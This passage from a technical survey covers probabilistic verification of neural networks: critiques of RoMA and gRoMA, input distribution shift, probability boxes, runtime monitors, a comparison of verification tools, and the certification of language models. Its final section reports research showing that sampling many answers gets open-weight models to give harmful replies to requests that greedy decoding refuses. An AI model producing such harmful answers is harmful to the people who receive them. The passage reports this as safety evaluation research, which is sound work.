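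Importance sampling, an older alternative, draws inputs from a distribution that favours violations and weights each one to correct for this. The estimate is right on average, but Levy and Katz object that a few inputs with large weights can throw it far off, and Webb and colleagues say that it scales poorly as the number of input dimensions grows. A confidence bound is possible if the weights have a known maximum, but in image problems that maximum is often enormous.

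### RoMA: inferring the tail from a normal curve

RoMA is the method of Levy and Katz for estimating how often random changes to an image lead to a wrong label. They considered counting violations directly, but rejected it because counterexamples are usually so sparse that it would take too many samples. RoMA instead draws a modest sample, typically 1,000 perturbed images, and extrapolates:

1. Run the network on each perturbed image and record the highest confidence score of any wrong label.
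2. Use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores look like draws from a normal distribution.
3. If they do not, replace each score x by (x^λ − 1)/λ, with λ chosen to make the result as close to normal as possible, and repeat the test. This is the Box–Cox transformation. If the scores fail again, return no result.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation, and use the normal curve to calculate how often a score would exceed a threshold, such as 0.6.

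In one of their examples, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated violation probability is about 4% per perturbed image.

Before the transformation, the scores for only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, under 13%, passed the normality test. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result for 90.48% of the images in one experiment and for 82% of queries in another that varied the size of the perturbations. The average estimated violation rate in the first experiment was 1.64%, but this leaves out the images without a result. If every perturbation of those images led to a violation, the average over all images would be about 11%.

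Levy and Katz argue that the normality test guarantees sound results, because RoMA returns no result when the scores are not normal. However, passing the test means only that the sample showed no clear departure from normality, and a sample of 1,000 contains almost no information about events rarer than one in 1,000. Suppose the scores follow a normal curve with the violation threshold six standard deviations above the mean, except that one perturbation in 10,000 causes a sudden jump to a confident wrong answer. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no jump. RoMA would then usually report a violation rate of about 10⁻⁹, although the true rate is 10⁻⁴. Without assuming normality, the same 1,000 perturbations would show only that the violation rate is at most 0.46%, at 99% confidence.

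Levy and Katz suggest that a larger sample can sometimes overcome a failed normality test, which can happen if the test failed by chance. But confidence scores lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot be exactly normal, and a larger sample makes small departures from normality easier to detect. Levy and Katz also report more failures with very small and very large perturbations, and argue that the middle range is more relevant. For a safety case, the perturbation sizes should come from the conditions the network will meet, even if the test fails more often at those sizes.

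### Does agreement with exact counts settle the matter?

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with exact counts of violations. The exact method finished within 24 hours for six small artificial networks.

| Network | Exact violation rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 s | 487 s |
| 2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 s | 458 s |
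| 2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 s | 466 s |
| 5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 s | 467 s |
| 5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 s | 486 s |
| 5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 s | 444 s |

The error never exceeds one percentage point. These are good estimates of common events, but every violation rate in the table is above 10%, where accuracy depends more on the middle of the curve than on the far tail. An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than a rate of 10⁻⁹. Simply counting violations among random inputs would be as accurate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 inputs are enough to estimate any violation rate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, without assuming a normal distribution. Networks this small can process that many inputs almost instantly.

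For five ACAS Xu networks, RoMA estimated violation rates between 0.8% and 2.8% in 10 to 15 minutes. The exact count did not finish in 24 hours, so the comparison shows that RoMA is faster but not that its estimates are accurate. Levy, Ashrov and Katz acknowledge that their comparison provides no guarantee that holds for all models, but Levy and Perl treat it as confirmation that statistical verification can provide the assurance needed for mission-critical uses. A more relevant comparison would use networks with known violation rates such as 10⁻⁶. For networks with few inputs, box-based proofs or very large samples could establish those rates.

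### gRoMA: from one image to a category

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA from single images to whole categories. The tool draws images of a category, skips those that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA around each of the others, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. It checks a slightly different property from RoMA's, namely that the category's score changes by less than 0.07 when each pixel value changes by up to 0.04. A score can be stable even when the label is wrong, which is one reason for skipping the misclassified images.

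The researchers tested a DenseNet image classifier with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images for each CIFAR-10 category. The average probability of a stable score ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. They expected a high score for aeroplanes because all the aeroplane images showed one type, the Airbus A320-200, which also occurs in the training data. The result is weak evidence that the network handles aeroplanes in general better than cats.

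The reported probability that the error exceeds five percentage points is at most 0.16%. For 100 scores between 0 and 1, the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a much weaker bound of exp(−2 × 100 × 0.05²), or 61%. To get the lower figure, the researchers assumed that the scores are normally distributed and replaced the range from 0 to 1 with a much narrower one, five standard deviations on either side of the average. A few very fragile images could lie far outside that range. Without the assumption, a margin of five points at 99% confidence requires 921 images per category, and even then the calculation treats RoMA's result for each image as exact.

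A five-point margin also leaves the claim far from aviation's limits, because a measured stability of 99.91% is then compatible with a score that is unstable for 5% of perturbed images. The researchers say the result depends on representative images, which an expert in the field may need to select, and they leave tests with other input distributions to future work.

Levy and Perl give the fullest account of the limits of RoMA and gRoMA. They describe both as academic methods that industry has not yet adopted, and say that the mathematical argument fails if the scores are not normally distributed, as happens with some changes to text. They also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic set of inputs and so certify an unsafe system. They call for a full trial on a real system.

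When the scores fail the normality test, they recommend either counting exhaustively or narrowing the range of perturbations until the scores pass. Narrowing the range is legitimate if the certificate covers only the new range and the system can detect inputs outside it. But if a developer tries many ranges and keeps one that passes, that range may have passed by chance, so the developer would have to repeat the test on fresh samples from it. Counting the violations in those samples would also give a valid bound on the failure rate, whether or not the scores are normal.

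## What if the inputs met in use differ from the assumed distribution?

A bound on the violation probability (p) is valid only for the input distribution used to obtain it, whether the bound is proved or comes from counting violations in fresh samples. The small network introduced at the beginning has p = 0.125% when both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. If the same network receives inputs uniform between 0.8 and 1, all of which were possible before, the triangle of counterexamples still has an area of 0.005, but the area of possible inputs shrinks from 4 to 0.04, so p rises to 12.5%.

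Even if only 1% of inputs come from that corner and the rest follow the original distribution, p doubles to about 0.25%, and the network no longer meets a tolerated rate of 0.2% per input.

Two rules limit how far p can rise. If no set of inputs becomes more than c times as likely as the engineers assumed, p rises by a factor of at most c. In the example c is 100, and p rises by exactly that factor. If the probability of every set of inputs changes by at most τ, p rises by at most τ. This second rule helps little at a tolerated rate of 10⁻⁹, since no survey of traffic could show that τ is so small. The first rule is more practical, because an engineer who trusts the assumed distribution to within a factor of ten can aim for a tenth of the tolerated rate. But it doesn't cover inputs that the assumed distribution left out, such as snow when all the data come from summer.

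### What is known about real disturbances

Researchers usually add independent uniform or Gaussian noise to each pixel because such noise is easy to sample and analyse. Wang and colleagues, who introduced non-parametric probabilistic robustness, call these choices "merely illustrative". In principle, a network's assessor should justify a distribution for each application, but Wang and colleagues think this is often infeasible.

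Real disturbances can depend on the image, unlike standard noise. Motion blur depends on how fast an object moves, and sensor noise can be worse in dark areas. A manufacturer can measure sensor noise by photographing a test chart, and weather records show how often it rains. It is harder to measure how strongly a low sun affects images from a worn lens behind a dirty windscreen. Crash reports are a poor substitute because they leave out the hours that other cars drove safely in similar glare.

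### Searching for the worst plausible noise

Non-parametric probabilistic robustness replaces the single assumed distribution with a set Ω of admissible ones and takes the worst result. For an image x with true label y, it is

min over ω in Ω of Pr[f(x′) = y], for x′ drawn from ω,

where each ω is a distribution on the inputs within ε of x.

The result depends heavily on Ω, so somebody still has to decide which distributions are plausible. For the small network, suppose Ω contains the uniform distributions on all squares inside the input region with sides of at least s. The worst square is in the bad corner, where p = 0.005/s² for s ≥ 0.1. This gives 0.5% for s = 1 and 12.5% for s = 0.2. With no minimum size, a square can fit entirely inside the triangle, and p is 100%.

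For images, Wang and colleagues train a small network to generate noise against a fixed classifier. The network uses features of the image to set the weights, centres and spreads of a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The method draws small noise patterns from this mixture, enlarges them to the size of the image and limits the change in each pixel to ε. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the gap between the scores of the right label and the highest-scoring wrong one. The researchers then add fresh noise from the trained mixture to test images and count how often the classifier is still right.

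The table shows some of their results for ε = 16/255, as percentages of the images that each classifier labels correctly without noise.

| Images | Classifier | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97.21 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.94 | 92.42 | 86.84 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 91.48 | 86.51 | 58.65 | 0.02 |
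| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 95.17 | 92.26 | 53.20 | 0.00 |

Across all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, the score under learned noise was 8 to 42 percentage points lower than under uniform noise. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the violation probability rose from 2.8% to 23.7%. ResNet-18 also dropped from first of four classifiers on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise to third under learned noise, so a developer who chose a network by its score under uniform noise could pick the wrong one. The gap was smaller for weaker noise. At ε = 4/255, the ResNet-18 score fell only from 99.71% to 96.77%.

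Wang and colleagues call the estimate conservative, but it is not a guaranteed bound, because the search may miss the worst distribution, and their results suggest that it does. They prove that letting the noise depend on the image cannot raise the true minimum. Yet with seven Gaussian components, ResNet-18 scored higher when the noise depended on the image (84.17%) than when it was the same for all images (73.25%). Noise that depended only on the label lowered the score further, to 64.88%. A safety case should therefore use the lowest score from several searches and treat even that as possibly too high.

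The learned noise also does not model any real sensor, because the method optimises it against the classifier instead of fitting it to measured disturbances. It shows how much a result depends on the noise assumption, but not how often the harmful noise would occur.

### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, uses partial knowledge of the inputs instead. It consists of two functions, L and U, that limit the cumulative distribution of an input:

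L(t) ≤ Pr[x₁ ≤ t] ≤ U(t) for every t.

Suppose engineers know only that each input of the small network exceeds 0.8 between 5% and 10% of the time. A counterexample requires both inputs to exceed 0.8. If the inputs are independent, this happens at most 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so p is between 0 and 1%. These limits are the tightest possible without more information, because the values above 0.8 could all be close to 0.8, where the output is safe, or all equal to 1. If the engineers also knew that each input reaches 0.9 at most 5% of the time, the upper limit would fall to 0.25%.

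Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, apply this idea to larger networks:

1. Replace each input's p-box with a list of intervals, each with a probability.
2. Combine the intervals of all the inputs into boxes. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of its intervals' probabilities.
3. Compute guaranteed output bounds for each box. The method uses zonotopes, shapes that keep track of how neurons depend on the same inputs.
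4. Add up the probabilities of the boxes that must violate the property to get a lower bound on p, and of those that might violate it to get an upper bound.

In one example, the probability that one output of a two-input network reaches 2 is about 25% for uniform inputs and 6.7% for normally distributed inputs over the same range. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the lower and upper bounds on p were 2.0 to 13.6 percentage points apart after 40 to 52 seconds. ProbStar, run with its usual approximations, took 3.5 to 10 times as long on a faster computer, and its bounds were farther apart for three of the nine networks. These tests used independent Gaussian inputs with known parameters, so they show that the method is fast but not how wide the bounds become when the distribution is uncertain.

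Independence is a strong assumption. If both inputs of the small network are exactly uniform between −1 and 1 but always equal, p is 2.5%, which is 20 times the value for independent inputs. Over all possible kinds of dependence, p ranges from 0 to 5%. When Goubault and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence in a simpler, interval-based version of their method, the upper limit on the probability of one event rose from 20% to 59%.

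Engineers often know something about how the inputs depend on each other, and using that knowledge would give narrower limits. A copula is a function that describes this dependence by joining the distributions of separate inputs into one joint distribution. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, show how to carry upper and lower limits on a copula through a network. They warn that a single precise model can create a "false sense of confidence" when the knowledge behind it is incomplete. They have not yet implemented the method, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, so it is unlikely to handle networks that process camera images soon.

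In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) run samples from the p-box through the network instead of whole sets. They prove error bounds that hold when the samples cover the p-box densely enough. On ACAS Xu, the method can be used alone or to help show how much of the zonotope method's range comes from loose bounds.

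### What a non-probabilistic certificate still assumes

A non-probabilistic certificate needs no assumption about the distribution of the inputs or the dependence between them, but it does not cover inputs outside its region. The small network's certificate for inputs between −1 and 0.94 remains true when the inputs move to the range from 0.8 to 1, but its coverage falls from 94% of inputs to 49%. Engineers therefore still need to know how often inputs fall outside the region and what the network does there.

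A system with two inputs can compare each value with 0.94 and switch to a fallback if either exceeds it. A similar check for images would reject almost every new camera image, because a local robustness certificate covers a small region around one stored photograph, and hardly any new image will lie within 8/255 of a stored one in every pixel.

### Monitoring inputs in service

Systems with many inputs need other checks, such as a runtime monitor, which follows the inputs or outputs during operation and raises an alarm when safety may be at risk. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that this avoids having to check every possible input beforehand.

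Many monitors are out-of-distribution detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data. The inputs may differ in appearance, for example because of rain on the lens, or in content, such as a type of vehicle absent from that data. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to camera-based aircraft landing, EASA is among the authorities that stress the need for such monitors. However, most existing detectors are for networks that label a whole image, and very few work for object detection, which is used to locate a runway or a pedestrian within an image.

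A detector that examines inputs one at a time would also miss the shift in the small network's inputs, because every input in the corner was already possible and only the frequencies changed. The monitor therefore has to look at many inputs together. Under the original distribution, both inputs exceed 0.8 in 1% of cases, so three such cases in a row have a probability of one in a million if they are independent. If successive inputs are correlated, as camera frames are, long runs are more common, and the monitor needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

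Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how well this works for classifiers that screen text prompts. The monitor compares the latest scores with reference scores, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). In 800 runs, it detected 86.8% of the shifts without raising an alarm on a matching stream that had no shift. With a window of 100 inputs, detection took 39.7 inputs on average. A car travelling at 100 km/h would cover about 110 metres before the alarm if its monitor needed 40 frames at ten frames a second.

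The shifts were drastic because mostly harmful prompts replaced harmless ones. Leong also notes that the test measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Subtle shifts are much harder to detect. With a window of 100 independent inputs, a monitor that may raise a false alarm in 5% of windows can reliably detect only gaps well above 14 percentage points. Moving 1% of the small network's inputs into the bad corner doubles p but creates a gap of only 0.9 points in each input's distribution. Detecting that gap would take a window of more than 20,000 inputs.

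The test of individual outputs in *DEM* is also a runtime monitor that passes doubtful answers to a human expert. It sets a separate threshold for each label, using correctly classified images and adversarial examples made from them. This calibration does not make the test reliable in new conditions, because a network can give a stable wrong answer in fog, for example. A human check is also too slow when the system must decide within a second.

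A monitor may itself fail, as an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, illustrates. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining in October 2024 how the system handles reduced visibility. By the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. It described the problem as a failure of the software that should detect degraded conditions and warn the driver. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists sun glare and fog as typical conditions. The case was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA requested more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes because the number of hours driven in such conditions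 is missing, but the crashes are a reason to test a monitor as strictly as the network it protects.

### When to certify again

If the operating conditions shift, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for updating both the description of those conditions and the safety evidence that depends on it. In practice, engineers should review a certificate when:

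- the network's weights, the sensor or the image processing changes;
- the system enters new conditions, such as another country or season;
- a monitor keeps raising alarms, or field data show that a disturbance is more common than assumed;
- violations occur more often than the certificate makes plausible.

For example, if p is at most 0.2%, the chance of seven or more violations in 1,000 independent inputs is below 0.5%. Counting violations works as a check only if someone can recognise a wrong answer in service. Software updates also need attention, even when they are meant to improve safety. The NHTSA investigation covers the timing and purpose of Tesla's updates and the company's own assessment of their effect on safety.

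Levy and Perl propose that anyone should be able to confirm or refute a certificate by repeating the test with the same tolerated rate and input domain. This is a good check on the original test, but they acknowledge that the reliability of statistical verification depends on how the samples are distributed. Fresh draws between −1 and 1 would keep confirming that the small network meets a rate of 0.2%, even if all its real inputs now came from the corner. After the inputs shift, a test has to draw its samples from a distribution based on current data.

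If only the input distribution has changed, engineers who have a proof can reuse the sets of inputs already shown to be safe or unsafe and recalculate only their probabilities. A sampled bound usually requires new draws, because the old sample may contain very few of the inputs that are now common. For example, only about 46 of 4,603 draws from the original distribution would fall in the corner square where the small network now operates. If the network itself has changed, engineers need a new proof or a new sample.

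## Which verification tools support probabilistic statements?

Few tools produce a probabilistic certificate directly. Of five well-known non-probabilistic verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NNV, PyRAT and CORA), only NNV has a documented mode for probabilistic claims, and that mode relies on sampling. Most tools built specifically for probabilistic verification are research code released with a single paper. Engineers therefore often have to combine a verifier with a separate probability calculation.

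### What the shared query format can express

Many verifiers read the property from a file in VNN-LIB, the format that the yearly competition uses. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the latest version. A query declares one or more networks and lists assertions about their inputs and outputs. The assertions are comparisons between sums and products, joined by "and" and "or". The verifier must decide whether any input makes all the assertions true.

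For the small network introduced at the beginning, the assertions would be that x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and that y ≤ 0. The correct answer is "satisfiable", with an input such as (1, 1) as a counterexample. Without a counterexample, the answer would be "unsatisfiable", often shortened to UNSAT.

The grammar cannot express an input distribution D or a tolerated rate p_max. A probabilistic tool can take the property from the file, but the user must supply D and p_max separately.

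Version 2.0 allows a query to refer to two copies of the same network, which suits global robustness. It also has a number type called "real". Users who choose this type let the verifier assume exact arithmetic and accept that rounding on an actual computer may make the answer wrong.

### One probabilistic mode among five verifiers

In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA describe their tools without mentioning a probabilistic mode. Marabou did not take part that year. *CAISAR* (2022), which describes a platform for running several verifiers, lists only reachability questions and combinations of linear constraints as queries Marabou can answer.

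NNV comes from Vanderbilt University, and Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe its latest version. Its probabilistic mode uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on known cases into a limit for new ones:

1. Run the network on sampled inputs and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its outputs.
2. Draw m fresh inputs from D and measure the surrogate's error on each.
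3. Sort the errors and choose one at or near the top of the list as the error limit.
4. Enlarge the surrogate's set of outputs by this limit and check whether the result overlaps the unsafe outputs.

Tumlin and colleagues tried this on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They chose three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random, and for each one NNV reported after about two minutes that the property held. With m = 9,230, the guarantee is that p is at most 0.1% per input, at 99.9% confidence.

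Direct counting would need the same number of samples, because the Clopper–Pearson method supports this bound with exactly 9,230 draws when one of them violates the property. Counting can also succeed when the enlarged set overlaps the unsafe outputs but the network hardly ever produces an unsafe output. The conformal method has the advantage of producing a set of outputs, which engineers can use when they analyze the next stage of the system, such as a controller that acts on the detector's results.

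NNV reports success as UNSAT in both its ordinary and probabilistic modes, so readers need to know which mode produced a result. In the ordinary mode, UNSAT means that no violation exists. In the probabilistic mode, a violation may still exist because the computed output set may omit the outputs of some inputs. If any step uses the conformal method, the final verdict is only probabilistic. NNV's entries in the 2025 and 2026 competitions included the probabilistic mode, but the 2025 scoring rules had no separate category for probabilistic answers.

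### Using a non-probabilistic verifier in a probabilistic certificate

Any sound verifier can replace CROWN in box splitting. Engineers divide the input region into cells and query the verifier twice per cell, once for an input that violates the property and once for an input that satisfies it. If no input violates the property, the whole cell is safe, and if no input satisfies it, the whole cell is a violation. The cells' probabilities under D then give lower and upper bounds on p, as before.

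In the small network, the cell where both inputs are at least 0.8 contains the violation (1, 1) and the safe input (0.8, 0.8). The query for a violation and the query for a safe input therefore both succeed, and the cell stays undecided until further cuts divide it.

The code released by Boetius and colleagues automates the process, using auto_LiRPA to compute output bounds. α,β-CROWN is built on the same library. A verifier can also check the region around each sampled input, as in the method of Blohm and colleagues. Each check is a proof, but the overall result has a confidence level because the inputs are sampled.

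Another approach is to sample only the part of a system that is hard to model. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, combines conformal prediction with symbolic verification. Suppose tests support the claim that a camera network's distance error stays below half a metre throughout 99.9% of drives. A verifier can then treat the error as an unknown value of up to half a metre. If it proves the car safe for every such error, the probability p of an unsafe drive is at most 0.1%, at the confidence level of the tests. If the 99.9% applied to each frame instead, the error could exceed half a metre at some point in up to 5% of 50-frame drives.

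### Tools for bounding the violation probability

The code of Boetius and colleagues accepts continuous, integer and categorical inputs, which may be unbounded. Its bounds on p are valid whenever the user stops it, apart from rounding errors. It is practical only when there are few inputs.

BaB-prob, the neuron-splitting tool of Wang and Tsiotras, handles far more inputs, but its published results rely on sampled probabilities. One test set contains the networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, with 400 to 800 inputs. At a tolerated rate of 5% per perturbed input, BaB-prob settled up to 97% of these problems and box splitting 94%. PROVEN, which uses a single linear bound, settled 92%, so most of the problems were easy. Wang and Tsiotras wrote their own version of PROVEN because its code is not public.

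The Python tool StarV includes ProbStar, a method that extends the star sets NNV uses in its ordinary mode. A star set consists of the points c + α₁v₁ + … + α_kv_k whose coefficients αᵢ satisfy given linear inequalities. ProbStar gives the coefficients a truncated normal distribution, so each set has a probability. This probability generally has no simple formula, so a user should check how the software calculates it and how large the numerical error could be.

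### Sampling tools

*SAVER* (2024) presents a Python toolbox that checks whether a network's output lies in a target set with a required probability. The toolbox only runs the network, so it does not need the weights. It draws inputs from the distribution D and measures how far each output lies outside the set, with negative values for outputs inside it. The largest value, θ, is how much the set must grow for the claim to hold.

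For the small network, the target set is the positive numbers. With 4,603 draws, θ would typically be about 0.065. This supports the claim, at 99% confidence, that y is at least −0.065 with probability at least 99.9%. The exact limit for 99.9% probability is −0.011, so the method's bound is conservative.

gRoMA, from Levy and colleagues, reads image classifiers in the Keras format and took less than 21 minutes per category in their tests. Its guarantee also depends on assumptions about normal distributions, which SAVER does not need.

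*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) presents a simpler conformal method for networks that label every pixel of an image. The method uses no surrogate and produces a box of likely outputs. The training inputs may come from any distribution, but the guarantee applies to the distribution of the later calibration inputs.

Zhao listed 15 papers on estimating probabilistic robustness and found no common benchmark for comparing their methods, so it is hard to say which sampling tool is best. Most of the methods were tested on image classifiers.

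### Model checkers for random behaviour

Engineers must consider sequences of events to get from errors on single inputs to the probability of an accident. The probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm take a list of a system's states, with the probabilities of moving between them, and calculate the probability of an event such as a collision within 30 steps. UPPAAL SMC, a statistical model checker, simulates a model many times and estimates this kind of probability with a confidence level.

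In one of the cases above, a miss by the braking network is followed by another 90% of the time, and the network just meets its limit of 10⁻⁴ for the probability of missing all ten frames of one critical second. If ten misses in a row at any time during a three-second approach would cause a crash, the probability rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, three times the limit. A model with eleven states, one for each number of consecutive misses from 0 to 10, is enough to calculate this.

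A large neural network cannot go into a PRISM or Storm model directly. For a controller with few inputs, engineers can divide the state space into cells and use a non-probabilistic verifier to find which actions the network could choose in each. If several actions are possible, the model includes them all, and PRISM or Storm calculates the worst-case probability. For a camera network, engineers can model its errors using rates measured in tests, but the uncertainty in those rates carries over to the result. UPPAAL can call external code, so a simulation can run the network itself.

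By default, PRISM and Storm update an approximation repeatedly until it changes very little, which does not guarantee an accurate answer. Both also have slower options that compute guaranteed bounds or exact values.

*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) uses a neural network as the certificate. A typical certificate of this kind is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. The probability of reaching an unsafe state from a state x is then at most V(x). The method trains a network to act as V and checks these conditions for every possible state. If the check finds a counterexample, the method adds it to the training data and retrains the network. In the published tests, the probability bounds were smaller than or comparable to those of existing symbolic methods.

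### What closed-loop tools can do

The tools in the 2026 ARCH competition for networks that control physical systems never give a probability. They compute every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states, and report that the property is verified, falsified or unknown. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 12 test problems. In most of them, the network reads the system's state at regular intervals and sets a control, and the system follows differential equations in between.

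| Tool | Cases reported | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

All four tools proved in under four seconds that a car with cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and needed 58 minutes. No tool proved the full spacecraft docking property. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons, and the properties covered at most 40 seconds.

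These results can support a probabilistic claim if the distribution of starting states is known. JuliaReach proved the docking property only when the range of each of the two starting velocities was halved. If starting states are uniformly distributed, the proof covers a quarter of them, so the probability p of a violation is at most 75% per docking. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach's proof covered a set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, or 10⁻¹² of the starting states. Dividing the starting states into parts and checking each part separately is more promising. If a tool proved the property for 1,000 of 1,024 equally likely parts, p would be at most about 2.3% per flight, even if the other 24 were undecided.

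One problem, based on an aircraft collision avoidance system, requires safety for every acceleration the pilot might choose. The tools considered only a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration or always the worst one. For some starting climb rates, only the middle choice is safe. A probabilistic model checker could assign each choice a probability if data on pilots were available.

A tool's verdict also depends on how it models the system. immrax assumes the network adjusts the control continuously instead of at intervals. It found that one pendulum controller violates the property, while the other three tools proved that it does not. For another problem, the results table lists the property as falsified by immrax, but the accompanying text says immrax verified it.

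### The tools compared

| Tool | Claim | Input distribution | Needs weights? | Guarantee | Largest system shown | Latest sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Marabou, PyRAT, CORA | No violation | None | Yes | Proof | VGG-16, 138 million parameters (α,β-CROWN) | α,β-CROWN and CORA competed in 2026, PyRAT in 2025 |
| NNV, conformal mode | p ≤ p_max | Any that can be sampled | No | Statistical | TinyYOLO detector | New version in 2026 |
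| Code of Boetius and colleagues | Bounds on p | Needs a formula for boxes | Yes | Proof, except for rounding | 8 inputs; 10,000 neurons | Released with 2025 paper |
| BaB-prob | p ≤ p_max | Gaussian in tests | Yes | Statistical as published | 3,072 inputs | Released with 2025 paper |
| ProbStar, in StarV | Bounds on p | Truncated normal | Yes | Proof, if the set probabilities are exact | 9 inputs, 5 layers of 20 neurons | StarV paper in 2025 |
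| SAVER | Output in a set with required probability | Any that can be sampled | No | Statistical | Limited mainly by time per run | Released with 2024 paper |
| gRoMA | Average stability per category | Sampled images with random changes | No | Statistical, assumes normality | 800,000 parameters | Released with 2023 paper |
| PRISM, Storm | Probability of an event in a model | Probabilities in the model | Only to derive the model | Calculation, with guaranteed bounds as an option | Millions of states | Long-running projects |
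| UPPAAL SMC | Probability of an event in a model | Probabilities in the model | No | Statistical | Limited mainly by simulation time | Long-running project |

### Choosing a tool

1. Write down the property, the input region, the distribution D, and the tolerated rate with its unit.
2. If an attacker could choose the inputs, or no violation is acceptable, use a non-probabilistic verifier.
3. If violations are tolerable, the inputs are few and D has a simple formula, try the code of Boetius and colleagues or ProbStar.
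4. If there are many inputs or the weights are unavailable, count violations in a random sample. Use SAVER to find a safety margin, or a conformal method if a later analysis needs a set of outputs.
5. If the claim concerns a sequence of events, use a closed-loop verifier to rule out violations. To bound their probability, use PRISM or Storm for a small model and simulation for a large one.

### Checking the output

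Rounding can affect both the network bounds and the probabilities. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point errors, and α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit precision. A counterexample should be rerun on the software that will be deployed. As a similar precaution, the organisers of the 2025 competition ignored the outputs that tools reported and recalculated them with a standard program.

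The deployed network's weights may also be less precise than those the tool analysed. NNV's ModelStar feature can bound the effect of such differences. In a test on 100 handwritten digits, it proved that 69 would keep their labels if the weights of one layer changed by up to 0.2%, roughly the effect of rounding to 8 bits, compared with 13 for an earlier method. ModelStar does not yet model the simplified arithmetic often used with such rounding.

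Samples must be independent. If ten parallel processes start from the same random seed, they draw the same inputs, so 10,000 results cover only 1,000 distinct inputs. Conformal methods also need calibration inputs that were not used to fit the surrogate.

The distribution in the tool's settings must match the one in the claim. The query file does not record this distribution, so engineers should keep the sampling code, the seed and all settings with the certificate.

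A safe estimate of a network's failure rate has to count timeouts as failures. Suppose a verifier checks the surroundings of 1,000 sampled inputs, proves 960 safe, finds counterexamples near 10 and runs out of time on 30. Leaving out the timeouts gives a failure rate of 1.0%, but the true rate in the sample could be as high as 4.0%. Engineers can't assume that the 30 resemble the rest, because a verifier is more likely to run out of time where the network is close to a violation.

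## Can language models and agents be certified in this way?

Language models can be certified this way in part, because sampling only requires running them. Researchers have already issued sampled certificates for commercial chatbots, but these cover narrow families of prompts, and most could not establish a failure rate below several per cent even for a model that never failed. Researchers can also estimate the rates of much rarer failures, but usually without a guaranteed bound.

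### Why text is harder than images

For images, a certified region can allow every pixel to change by up to ε. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The property is also harder to check, because a person or, often, another language model has to judge whether an answer is harmful. A certificate then bounds how often answers are judged harmful, which may differ from how often they are harmful.

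Most chatbots also use randomness to generate answers. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each prompt x therefore has its own probability q(x) of leading to a harmful answer, and the violation probability p is the average of q(x) over prompts drawn from the input distribution D.

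Testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful answers that a model gives only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

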